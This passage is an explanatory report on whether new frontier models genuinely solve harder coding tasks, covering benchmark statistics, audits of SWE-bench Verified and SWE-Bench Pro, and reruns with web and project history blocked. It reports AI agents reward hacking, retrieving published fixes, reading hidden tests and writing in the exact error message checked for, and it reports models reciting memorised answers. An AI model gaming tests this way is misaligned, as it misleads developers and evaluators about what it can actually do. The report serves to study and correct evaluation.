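# Do new frontier models solve harder software problems, or only write better and cost less?

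## What can improve in a new model version, and how improvement is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals release new versions every few weeks or months, and software engineering is one of the main uses. A programmer gives the model a codebase and a request, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a change to submit. The companies announce each version as better than the last. "Better" can mean that the model fixes bugs it used to fail on, or only that it writes tidier code and clearer summaries, works faster or costs less. All of these are useful, but a team stuck on a hard bug needs the first.

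OpenAI's release of November 17, 2026 combines nearly all of these. The company released two models that day, GPT-6.2 Astra for difficult projects and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* centers on two claims, that both models give better results on demanding tasks and that they do so with fewer output tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers pay by the token.)

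Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The gain was 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of multistep professional work, and 9 points on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. Neither benchmark is mainly a test of software engineering. The article's coding figure comes from FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark by the company Cognition, on which Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Because those two models came out on the same day, the comparison shows how much a buyer can save but not whether either model solves more than the one it replaced.

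Other claims concern the quality of the output: documents that follow a user's template more closely, better-looking websites, and cleaner code. OpenAI titled the coding part of its announcement "Efficient workflows with cleaner code style". Astra's tokens cost $8 per million for input and $40 per million for output, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, while Sol's rates did not change. OpenAI also reported that Astra did its work on Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of its predecessor's cost. A 20% price cut can't account for that by itself, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens and from a steeper discount on text the system has already processed. A new option, Ultrafast, makes the same models respond sooner.

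Outside testers found the same mix of results. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own benchmarks, reports that Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index but about the same on its Coding Agent Index. Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the coding index, mostly because it more often left key facts out of its answers on one question-answering test. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that in most of OpenAI's own graphs, the top scores of Anthropic's models are similar to those of Astra and Sol, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a far lower cost.

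Comparisons with "the previous version" need care because the gains for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol cover different stretches of time. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) explains that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Astra's gains are therefore measured against GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, while Sol's are measured against GPT-6.1 Sol, which is about seven weeks old.

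### Hard-task gain and reliability gain

A new model version can solve more tasks in two ways. A hard-task gain is a higher chance of solving tasks that the previous version rarely or never solved, at a comparable budget. A reliability gain is a lower failure rate on tasks that the previous version already solved some of the time. The budgets need to be comparable because a new version given ten times the budget may solve problems that the old version failed, but the old version might also have solved them with a larger budget.

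A single average score cannot separate the two. Take an invented test with 60 easy tasks, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones, and two possible successors to an old version:

| Tasks | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 48 solved (80%) | 57 solved (95%) | 48 solved (80%) |
| 30 medium | 12 solved (40%) | 15 solved (50%) | 18 solved (60%) |
| 10 hard | 0 solved (0%) | 0 solved (0%) | 6 solved (60%) |
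| All 100 | 60 | 72 | 72 |

A launch post could truthfully describe either successor as a 12-point improvement. Version A's gain comes entirely from better reliability. Half of version B's gain also comes from better reliability, on medium tasks, and the other half comes from tasks on which the old version scored zero.

Which version is better depends on the tasks a team has. A team that gives the model many routine tickets should want version A, since it cuts failures on easy tasks from twelve to three and somebody has to clean up after each failure. Version A doesn't help a team with a problem that no model has yet solved. The tie at 72 also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Without the ten hard tasks, A would lead B by 80% to 73%, while adding more hard tasks would put B ahead.

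An unchanged average is just as hard to interpret, because a version that gained six hard tasks and lost six easy ones would still score 60. Astra's flat result on the Coding Agent Index is therefore evidence against a broad improvement in coding, but it does not rule out a gain on the hardest tasks offset by losses on easier ones. Checking for that requires results for each task, or at least for each band of difficulty.

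Software tasks can be difficult for different reasons. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran six combinations of model and agent software on 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks. Successful runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out across the codebase, in simpler code with fewer dependencies and less recent editing. They also found that every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of three measures of what the change involved, even where both had the same label, such as "feature implementation", so a task on one benchmark may be hard for reasons that never come up on another.

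### How a coding benchmark runs

Most coding benchmarks of this kind start from a change human programmers have already made. The builders restore a repository (a project's code together with its history) to the version just before that change, which Shayanfar and colleagues call the base commit, and pair it with a task description. In SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, the description is the bug report or request that users posted on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Other benchmarks have a language model write the description, and some add hints, such as the names and inputs of the functions to be written. These hints change what the test measures, because working out which functions a change needs is part of the job.

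The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and sets its limits. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. Shayanfar and colleagues call this software a scaffold and use "harness" for the system that sets up tasks and checks the results. The person running the test also chooses an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before and while it acts. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's developer documentation lists five levels from low to max, with medium as the default. Artificial Analysis reports headline scores at max, so a developer who keeps the default is using a lower setting than the one behind those scores.

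When the model stops or runs out of time, the benchmark collects its changes in a patch, a record of the lines the model added and removed. It then applies the patch and runs hidden tests, which are automated checks that the model has not seen. At least some of these tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference solution, which is the change that the humans made. The model's patch has to pass the tests, but it need not resemble the reference solution. The pass rate, often written as pass@1, is the share of single attempts that pass.

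Shayanfar and colleagues use "resolved" to mean only that the benchmark accepted the run. They note that a project's maintainers might still reject the patch and that the tests may not cover all the behaviour that matters. In their study, Claude Opus 4.6's passing patches were larger than the human ones on one feature benchmark and smaller on another. A pass rate measures none of this, so FrontierCode 2.0 tries to address this by grading whether a maintainer would merge the change.

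### What else can raise a score

A pass rate can rise without the model getting better at solving problems. Two of the causes come from building tests out of public project history. The bug report, the fix and often the tests have been online for years, so a model trained since then may have them in its training data (contamination). The model may also find the published fix during the test, through a web search or in leftover project history (answer retrieval). A remembered or copied fix works as well on a hard task as on an easy one, so either can look like an improvement on hard tasks. Whole benchmarks can also be faulty, with tests that reject correct work. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that 60% of its general index now rests on private test sets or withheld answers as a defence.

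The harness is another cause, and companies often change it along with the model. OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finished 1.9 times as fast as before, but that figure combines the new model with an updated Codex harness. A buyer may not mind, since both arrive together. Measuring the model's contribution requires running the old and new models in the same harness, which is hardly possible for some products. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI documented GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. A change to the router alone could change the score.

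This is why careful reports attach a coding score to a combination of model, harness and setting. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 67 on the Coding Agent Index when run in Codex at max effort, and compares it with Anthropic's models running in Claude Code.

Reasoning effort deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it is so easy to turn up. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, has each new model draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the high setting, 17.70 at xhigh and 88.71 at max, compared with 18.37, 33.85 and 63.21 for GPT-6 Astra. The new version was cheaper at the two lower settings but cost 40% more at max, despite its lower price per token. One drawing per setting is too little evidence for planning a budget, but it does show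 that the same label can stand for quite different amounts of work in two versions. OpenAI's documentation advises developers moving to GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the family, to compare it with its predecessor at the same reasoning effort. That is reasonable advice, but spending can still differ at the same setting. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the new version gained 4 points on the general index while using roughly 10 to 30% more output tokens than its predecessor across the effort levels. Some of those points may have come from the extra tokens.

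Scores can also change because the test changes. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index in September. In late October the firm replaced several of the component benchmarks, and the same model scored 57. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the revised index. Its improvement over GPT-6 Astra is five points on that version, but only one point if its score is compared with the September result. A change to the test can also overstate a new model's improvement.

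The model that reviewers test may also differ from the one that customers get. Some early testers complained that the GPT-6.2 models got stuck in loops and gave up on tasks too soon. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

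### How large a difference has to be

Suppose all of that is under control: same tasks, same harness, comparable spending. There is still luck. A benchmark contains some tasks and could have contained others, and a model that solves a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the pass rate as an estimate of how the model would do on an endless supply of similar tasks. If the model attempts each of $n$ tasks once and passes a share $p$ of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is

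$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

A score of 72 out of 100 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28/100} = 0.045$, or 4.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%. With 500 tasks, the size of the widely used SWE-bench Verified, the standard error falls to 2 points.

The difference between two versions' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both scores have sampling error. If the old version scores 60 and the new one 72, each on its own sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 6.6 points. The 95% interval around the 12-point gain then runs from about −1 to +25, so the result is just compatible with no gain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, includes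 a calculator for how many tasks a test needs. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 60% to 72% four times out of five takes about 240 tasks per version, and detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500.

Running both versions on the same tasks is a cheap remedy. Most of the spread in scores comes from some tasks being easier than others, and when one subtracts the old version's result from the new version's on each task separately, the shared part of that difficulty cancels. Miller's formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of the gap shows by how much:

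$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{new}})}{n}$$

Here $x$ is a version's chance of solving a given task, and the covariance is large when both versions tend to solve the same tasks. Repeating each task several times also helps, because it averages out random variation between attempts.

The invented test shows both effects. Assume that every task in a band has that band's chance of success on every attempt. The standard error of the 12-point gain, in points, is then:

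| Design | Old version against A | Old version against B |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, one attempt each | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Same tasks, one attempt each | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Same tasks, five attempts each | 2.4 | 3.2 |

With five attempts per task, the interval for version B's gain runs from about 6 to 18 points, so the gain is clearly real. But pairing alone narrowed the interval much less for B than for A. How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two versions' scores, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also states, and B weakened that correlation by doing well on tasks the old version had little or no chance of solving. A hard-task gain is therefore somewhat harder to detect in the average than a reliability gain of the same size.

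*evalci* warns that an analyst who treats five attempts at each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results will report too small a standard error. Related tasks cause the same problem. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Coding tasks taken from the same repository could plausibly have the same effect. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

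The evidence on the hard tasks is even weaker, because the invented test has only ten of them. Suppose the old version solves none and version B solves six, with one attempt at each task. If the two were equally able, each task on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one, and all six would favour the same version in about one in 32 such tests. This is decent evidence that something changed, but the size of the change is uncertain, because with ten tasks the interval around B's 60% runs from roughly 30% to 90%. A single failure also does not show that the old version cannot solve a task. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases.

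Testing a new version only on tasks that the old version failed can overstate the improvement. In the invented test, the old version fails 40 tasks on its first pass (12 easy, 18 medium and 10 hard). If the same old version tries those 40 again, it will solve about 17, because it can solve most of them on some attempts. A successor with no improvement could therefore "solve 42% of the tasks its predecessor failed". Evaluators can avoid this error by using one batch of old-version runs to select the hard tasks, then running both versions on them afresh. The old version's score on the fresh runs is the baseline, and only the new version's margin over it counts as a gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, a null test that compares two samples from the same model.

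## Audits of public coding benchmarks

On the best-known public benchmarks, some hidden tests fail correct work, others pass incorrect work, and many of the tasks that look hardest are faulty. The statistics above include these errors because they count every pass as a solved task and every failure as an unsolved one.

### From merged fix to benchmark task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (changes that programmers submit to a project for review) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and edited the project's test files. They then dropped any that did not make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of them.

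The weak point of this method is that a programmer wrote the tests to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. In 60% of the tasks, only one test distinguishes the fixed code from the unfixed code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for such problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers took part, with three checking each task for a clear description and fair tests. They discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks and kept 500. Epoch AI was once confident that only 5 to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

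The data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder and cleaner successor to SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. They left out such small edits, and the reference solutions in the new benchmark average 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, they took public code only from projects with copyleft licences, whose terms should discourage companies from training on it, and bought private code from startups. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks.

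Pro's builders also tried to fix the problem of tests that expect one particular solution. For each task, people wrote a list of requirements and gave the names of any new functions that the tests call. When Deng and colleagues withheld these additions, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Most of its passes therefore depended on details that the tests check but the problem statement leaves out, and a task was broken if the writers missed one of those details.

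### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

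The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks reviewed. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the description did not specify. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functionality that the description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pyreverse, a tool that comes with the Python code checker Pylint, draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that its diagrams ignored type hints, such as a class's declaration that a value `a` is a string. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function, `get_annotation`. The complaint never mentions that name, but the hidden test file imports the function before it runs any test.

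Suppose a model solves the problem correctly but names its function `read_type_hint`. Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error, so the benchmark records a failure without checking any diagrams. To pass, the model has to provide a function named `get_annotation` in the expected file, which it might do by luck or because it has seen the original fix.

The original change behind the task sympy-18199 fixed three bugs in one function. The hidden tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one of the bugs. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug correctly and still failed the tests.

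The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 difficult tasks, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. Choosing tasks that a model fails is also more likely to turn up tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient.

Even 82 flawed tasks can make Verified nearly useless for detecting improvement on hard tasks. A model that scores 80.9% has failed about 95 tasks. If those include all 82 flawed ones, a successor can improve on only about 13 sound tasks, and solving all of them would add less than three percentage points.

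Yet models did pass some of the flawed tasks, which first made OpenAI suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of the Django software.

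OpenAI then tested for memorised answers by questioning models. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each task. GPT-5 then had up to 15 turns to get the same details from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much new information each model revealed, and where the contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three models reproduced parts of reference solutions. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only the ID of a Django task, returned details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

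Gemini's answer is the most convincing of these, because nobody can work out a fix from a task ID. GPT-5.2's best example is weaker because the fix was only two lines long and the hint in the question suggested most of it. OpenAI picked these transcripts as examples of strong contamination, so they show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, or how many points this added to their scores.

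### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on July 8 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The post reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

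Part of that rise probably doesn't come from better models. The starting figure is GPT-5's launch score from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). In the paper by Deng and colleagues, that score comes from a run at medium effort, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. Such limits can lower a score substantially. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under them, but the same model scored 42.7% on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which allowed up to 250 turns and had no cost cap.

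The audit began with an automated filter, which checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

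OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: overly strict tests, prompts that omit something the tests require, misleading prompts, and tests that check too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose prompt specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the prompt fails.

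OpenAI had something to gain from Pro's retirement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and 64 to 84 on other tests. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. There is also independent evidence that Pro's tests are weak.

### Scores above the ceiling

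The best score was 80.3%, which is higher than the roughly 70% possible if about 30% of the tasks are broken, every broken task rejects correct work, and the model solves problems honestly. At least one of these three assumptions must therefore be wrong.

One part of the answer is that tests which check too little do not hold anyone back. They let incomplete fixes through, and they let complete ones through as well. The agent review gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Adding those tasks back raises the ceiling:

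| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Ceiling if no broken task is passable | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken mainly because tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Ceiling if those tasks are passable | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Tasks by which a score of 80.3% exceeds that ceiling | about 26 | about 36 |

The two reviews give different counts of broken tasks but almost the same ceiling, and the best model's score of 80.3% is above both ceilings. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that an honest solver should fail because of their tests or prompts. That minimum assumes that it passed every task an honest solver could pass. If it passed only 90% of those, it must also have passed 82 of the remaining 170, by the agents' count.

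The model may have known the original fix, from training or from looking it up. It may have guessed the missing detail from the conventions of the surrounding code, which is a real engineering skill. Or the reviewers may have called some tasks broken that are only unfair, so that a model passes on some attempts and fails on others. Readers cannot tell from the total score which of these explanations apply.

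A reported score on Verified is also higher than its flawed tasks should allow. If none of the 82 flawed tasks could be passed, the maximum score would be 83.6%. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model, gives its score as 93.9%, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed at least 51 of the 82. The summary also reports that the model's gains remained after filtering for memorised answers, which would suggest that many of the flawed tasks were passable.

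### What happens when someone repairs the tests

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that a model carries out at a command line. Its builders tested for ways to cheat and had people and AI models review the tasks before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found 28 tasks that needed repair. In 16 of them, the tests did not match the instructions. Twelve depended on outside software or web content that had since changed, and eight had problems with their computing environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

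Pass rates on some tasks changed considerably in the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Across all the models tested, the pass rate on polyglot-c-py rose from 5% to 80%. The repair changed only the tests, so models had already been solving the task but failing the old tests. Pass rates on four more tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%. Repairs also removed passes that models had not earned. The pass rate on overfull-hbox fell from 53% to 37% because the old version was missing data it needed to recognise wrong answers.

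Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The rankings were nearly the same (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order), and no combination moved more than three places. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted, while the two weakest combinations fell further behind. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the faults had mostly been hiding successes that only strong models could achieve, which shows that broken tasks can hide real gains on hard problems as well as create false ones.

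*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong patches that pass Verified's tests, an error that OpenAI's audit was bound to miss. A language model wrote extra tests for the code around each reference solution, then wrote faulty variants of the solution that still passed and added tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 passing patches checked from the top 30 systems on Verified's leaderboard, 2,184, about one in five, failed the stronger tests. The systems' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and all 30 systems changed rank.

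Pro's tests were no better. Yu and colleagues found gaps in the tests for 97 of the 150 Pro tasks they checked, and scores on that sample fell by 16.46 points. They sampled only tasks that at least one system had passed, so the figure does not apply to all of Pro, but the gaps show that a hard benchmark can still have weak tests.

Stronger tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where their new tests required quirks of the reference solution, and they corrected those tests. Leaving those tasks out reduces the average drop to 11.22 points. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In their leading example, 25 patches to Django failed because they did not convert a non-text database password, such as a number, to text. That could cause a crash, but the request, as the paper summarises it, does not mention such passwords. OpenAI's reviewers might have called that test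 too wide. The one-in-five figure is therefore best read as an estimate that depends on how much a fix should cover beyond the request.

### Whether flaws cancel out between versions

People often defend flawed benchmarks by arguing that they still work for comparisons. Bad tests, they say, shift the scores of the old and new versions of a model by the same number of points, so the difference between the scores stays correct.

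The regraded scores from Yu and colleagues allow a direct check. Besides the leaderboard's top 30, they regraded patches from SWE-bench's "Bash Only" comparison, in which every model runs in the same simple harness. Several pairs there are successive versions from one company:

| Old and new version | Gain, original tests (points) | Gain, stronger tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
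| GLM-4.5 to GLM-4.6 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +5.8 | +8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | +6.8 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | +20.6 | +16.0 |

The defence holds fairly well here. All three gains of more than five points remained, and two grew. But the sizes of the gains changed by up to 4.6 points, and GPT-5.1 went from slightly ahead of GPT-5 to slightly behind it. A gain of a point or two on Verified was never strong evidence, given the sampling error on 500 tasks, and weak tests are another reason to ignore it.

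This check covers only tests that are too lenient. When tests are too strict, the flaws cancel out only if both versions are equally able to pass them, which takes knowledge of the original fix. Newer versions may have more of that knowledge because they usually train on more recent data. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of 2023, which gave little sign of memorised fixes, but the models of the time solved so few tasks that the comparison could not have shown much. By 2026, models from three companies could reproduce fixes from memory.

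Exposure to benchmark answers could raise scores enough to matter. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of Verified. If a predecessor had failed all of them, and the new version passed them only because it had seen the answers, the score would rise by 6.2 points with no improvement in engineering. That is slightly more than the top score's entire 6-point rise in the six months before the audit. Exposure doesn't necessarily grow with each new model, since a company can filter benchmark data out of its next training run. Pro also seems less affected. When OpenAI questioned models about it, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

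The two versions being compared are also sometimes tested on different sets of tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of Verified's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while later Anthropic models ran on all 500. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23 would score 71.6% on the full set.

Very large gains are harder to attribute to broken tasks alone. The top score on Pro rose by 57 points, and even by the engineers' stricter count, only 34.1% of the tasks are broken. If all of those had gone from fail to pass, at least 23 points would still have come from tasks that neither review found to be broken. Bigger budgets probably account for some of those points, and copied answers could account for others.

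## Reruns of the same benchmarks with the answers removed or the tasks changed

An audit can show that a model copied fixes, but finding out how it would have scored without them takes a second run. The experimenter keeps the model, tasks and hidden tests the same, blocks one way of copying the answer, and measures how far the score falls. Doing this for an old and a new version of the model shows how much of the improvement between them depended on that kind of copying.

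### Closing the web and the project history

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, ran this experiment in 2026, and Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the results. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Cursor first had an auditor model read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out.

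Most of the copying was from the public web. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the merged change or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project history that came with the code, which still contained the later fix. In a few more blatant cases, agents found the tests themselves. One found a web page that exposed a task's hidden tests and reference solution, and another obtained the hidden tests and wrote in the exact error message they checked for.

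Models sometimes inferred that a fix already existed. One task used a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but couldn't, because the copy of jq on the test machine already included the fix. The agent concluded that the bug had been fixed and searched for the solution.

For the rerun, Cursor built a strict harness that removes the project history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks the network, except for an approved list of sites for installing software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

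The 87.1% score came from Cursor's standard setup. According to TerminalFeed, Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 was 69.2%, lower than even the strict result. Cursor's experiment therefore shows how much an unprotected setup can add to a score, but not that Anthropic's launch figure was too high.

### Copied fixes that the model did not need

The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on copying. Copied passes made up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%), but closing both routes lowered the model's score by only 14.1 points. If its other passes held steady, Opus 4.8 solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks when it could no longer look up the answers.

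Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, reports in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) that one frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, close to the loss that Cursor measured.

This may also explain an apparent conflict over Opus 4.6. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the data company Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix from the project history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed. Cursor found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which is compatible with Datacurve's finding if the model mostly copied fixes for bugs it could have fixed anyway. The two companies may also have given the model different instructions.

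The tasks that a model passed originally but fails in the rerun matter most for judging a new version. They are mostly tasks that it could pass only with access to the fix, so on an ordinary leaderboard each one looks like a hard problem newly solved. A few of these failures will be due to chance. Dan and colleagues mention another repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were closed, while 15 failures became passes. Those 15 roughly indicate how many results change for unrelated reasons.

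### How much of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 remains

Cursor also reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, with several versions of the same models. At maximum effort, the standard score rises from 76.33% for Opus 4.6 to 91.16% for Opus 4.8, a gain of 14.8 points. In the strict harness, it rises from 76.06% to 82.03%, a gain of 6.0 points. The share of the gain that disappears is

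$$1 - \frac{82.03 - 76.06}{91.16 - 76.33} = 1 - \frac{5.97}{14.83} \approx 0.60$$

About 60% of the apparent improvement therefore depended on access to the web or the project history. The same calculation is possible for other pairs in Jain's table:

| Old and new version (effort setting) | Gain, standard harness (points) | Gain, strict harness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 (max) | +14.8 | +6.0 |
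| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 (high) | +7.0 | +4.0 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 (max) | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 (high) | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (high) | +0.5 | +1.4 |

The 60% figure applies only at maximum effort. At high effort, 42% of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 disappears. Raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort adds 8.1 points in the standard harness but only 2.8 in the strict one, so most of the benefit seems to have come from finding published fixes.

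The remaining 6.0 points are probably a real gain, though Cursor's table has no error margins. If each version had attempted a separate set of 300 tasks once, the 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to +12.5. Using the same tasks for both versions narrows it. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 4.7 in the strict harness at all five effort settings, by 1.5 to 2.1 points each time. These five comparisons use the same tasks, so they aren't independent, but luck on individual attempts would be unlikely to produce such similar margins. The averages don't show whether the gain comes from solving harder tasks or from solving tasks more reliably.

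OpenAI's models scored between 1.1 and 3.8 points lower in the strict harness than in the standard one. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equal in both. Closing the routes did reverse the order of two models from different companies. GPT-5.4 at xhigh led Opus 4.6 at max by 2.7 points in the standard harness and trailed it by 0.9 in the strict one.

### Later versions that copied less

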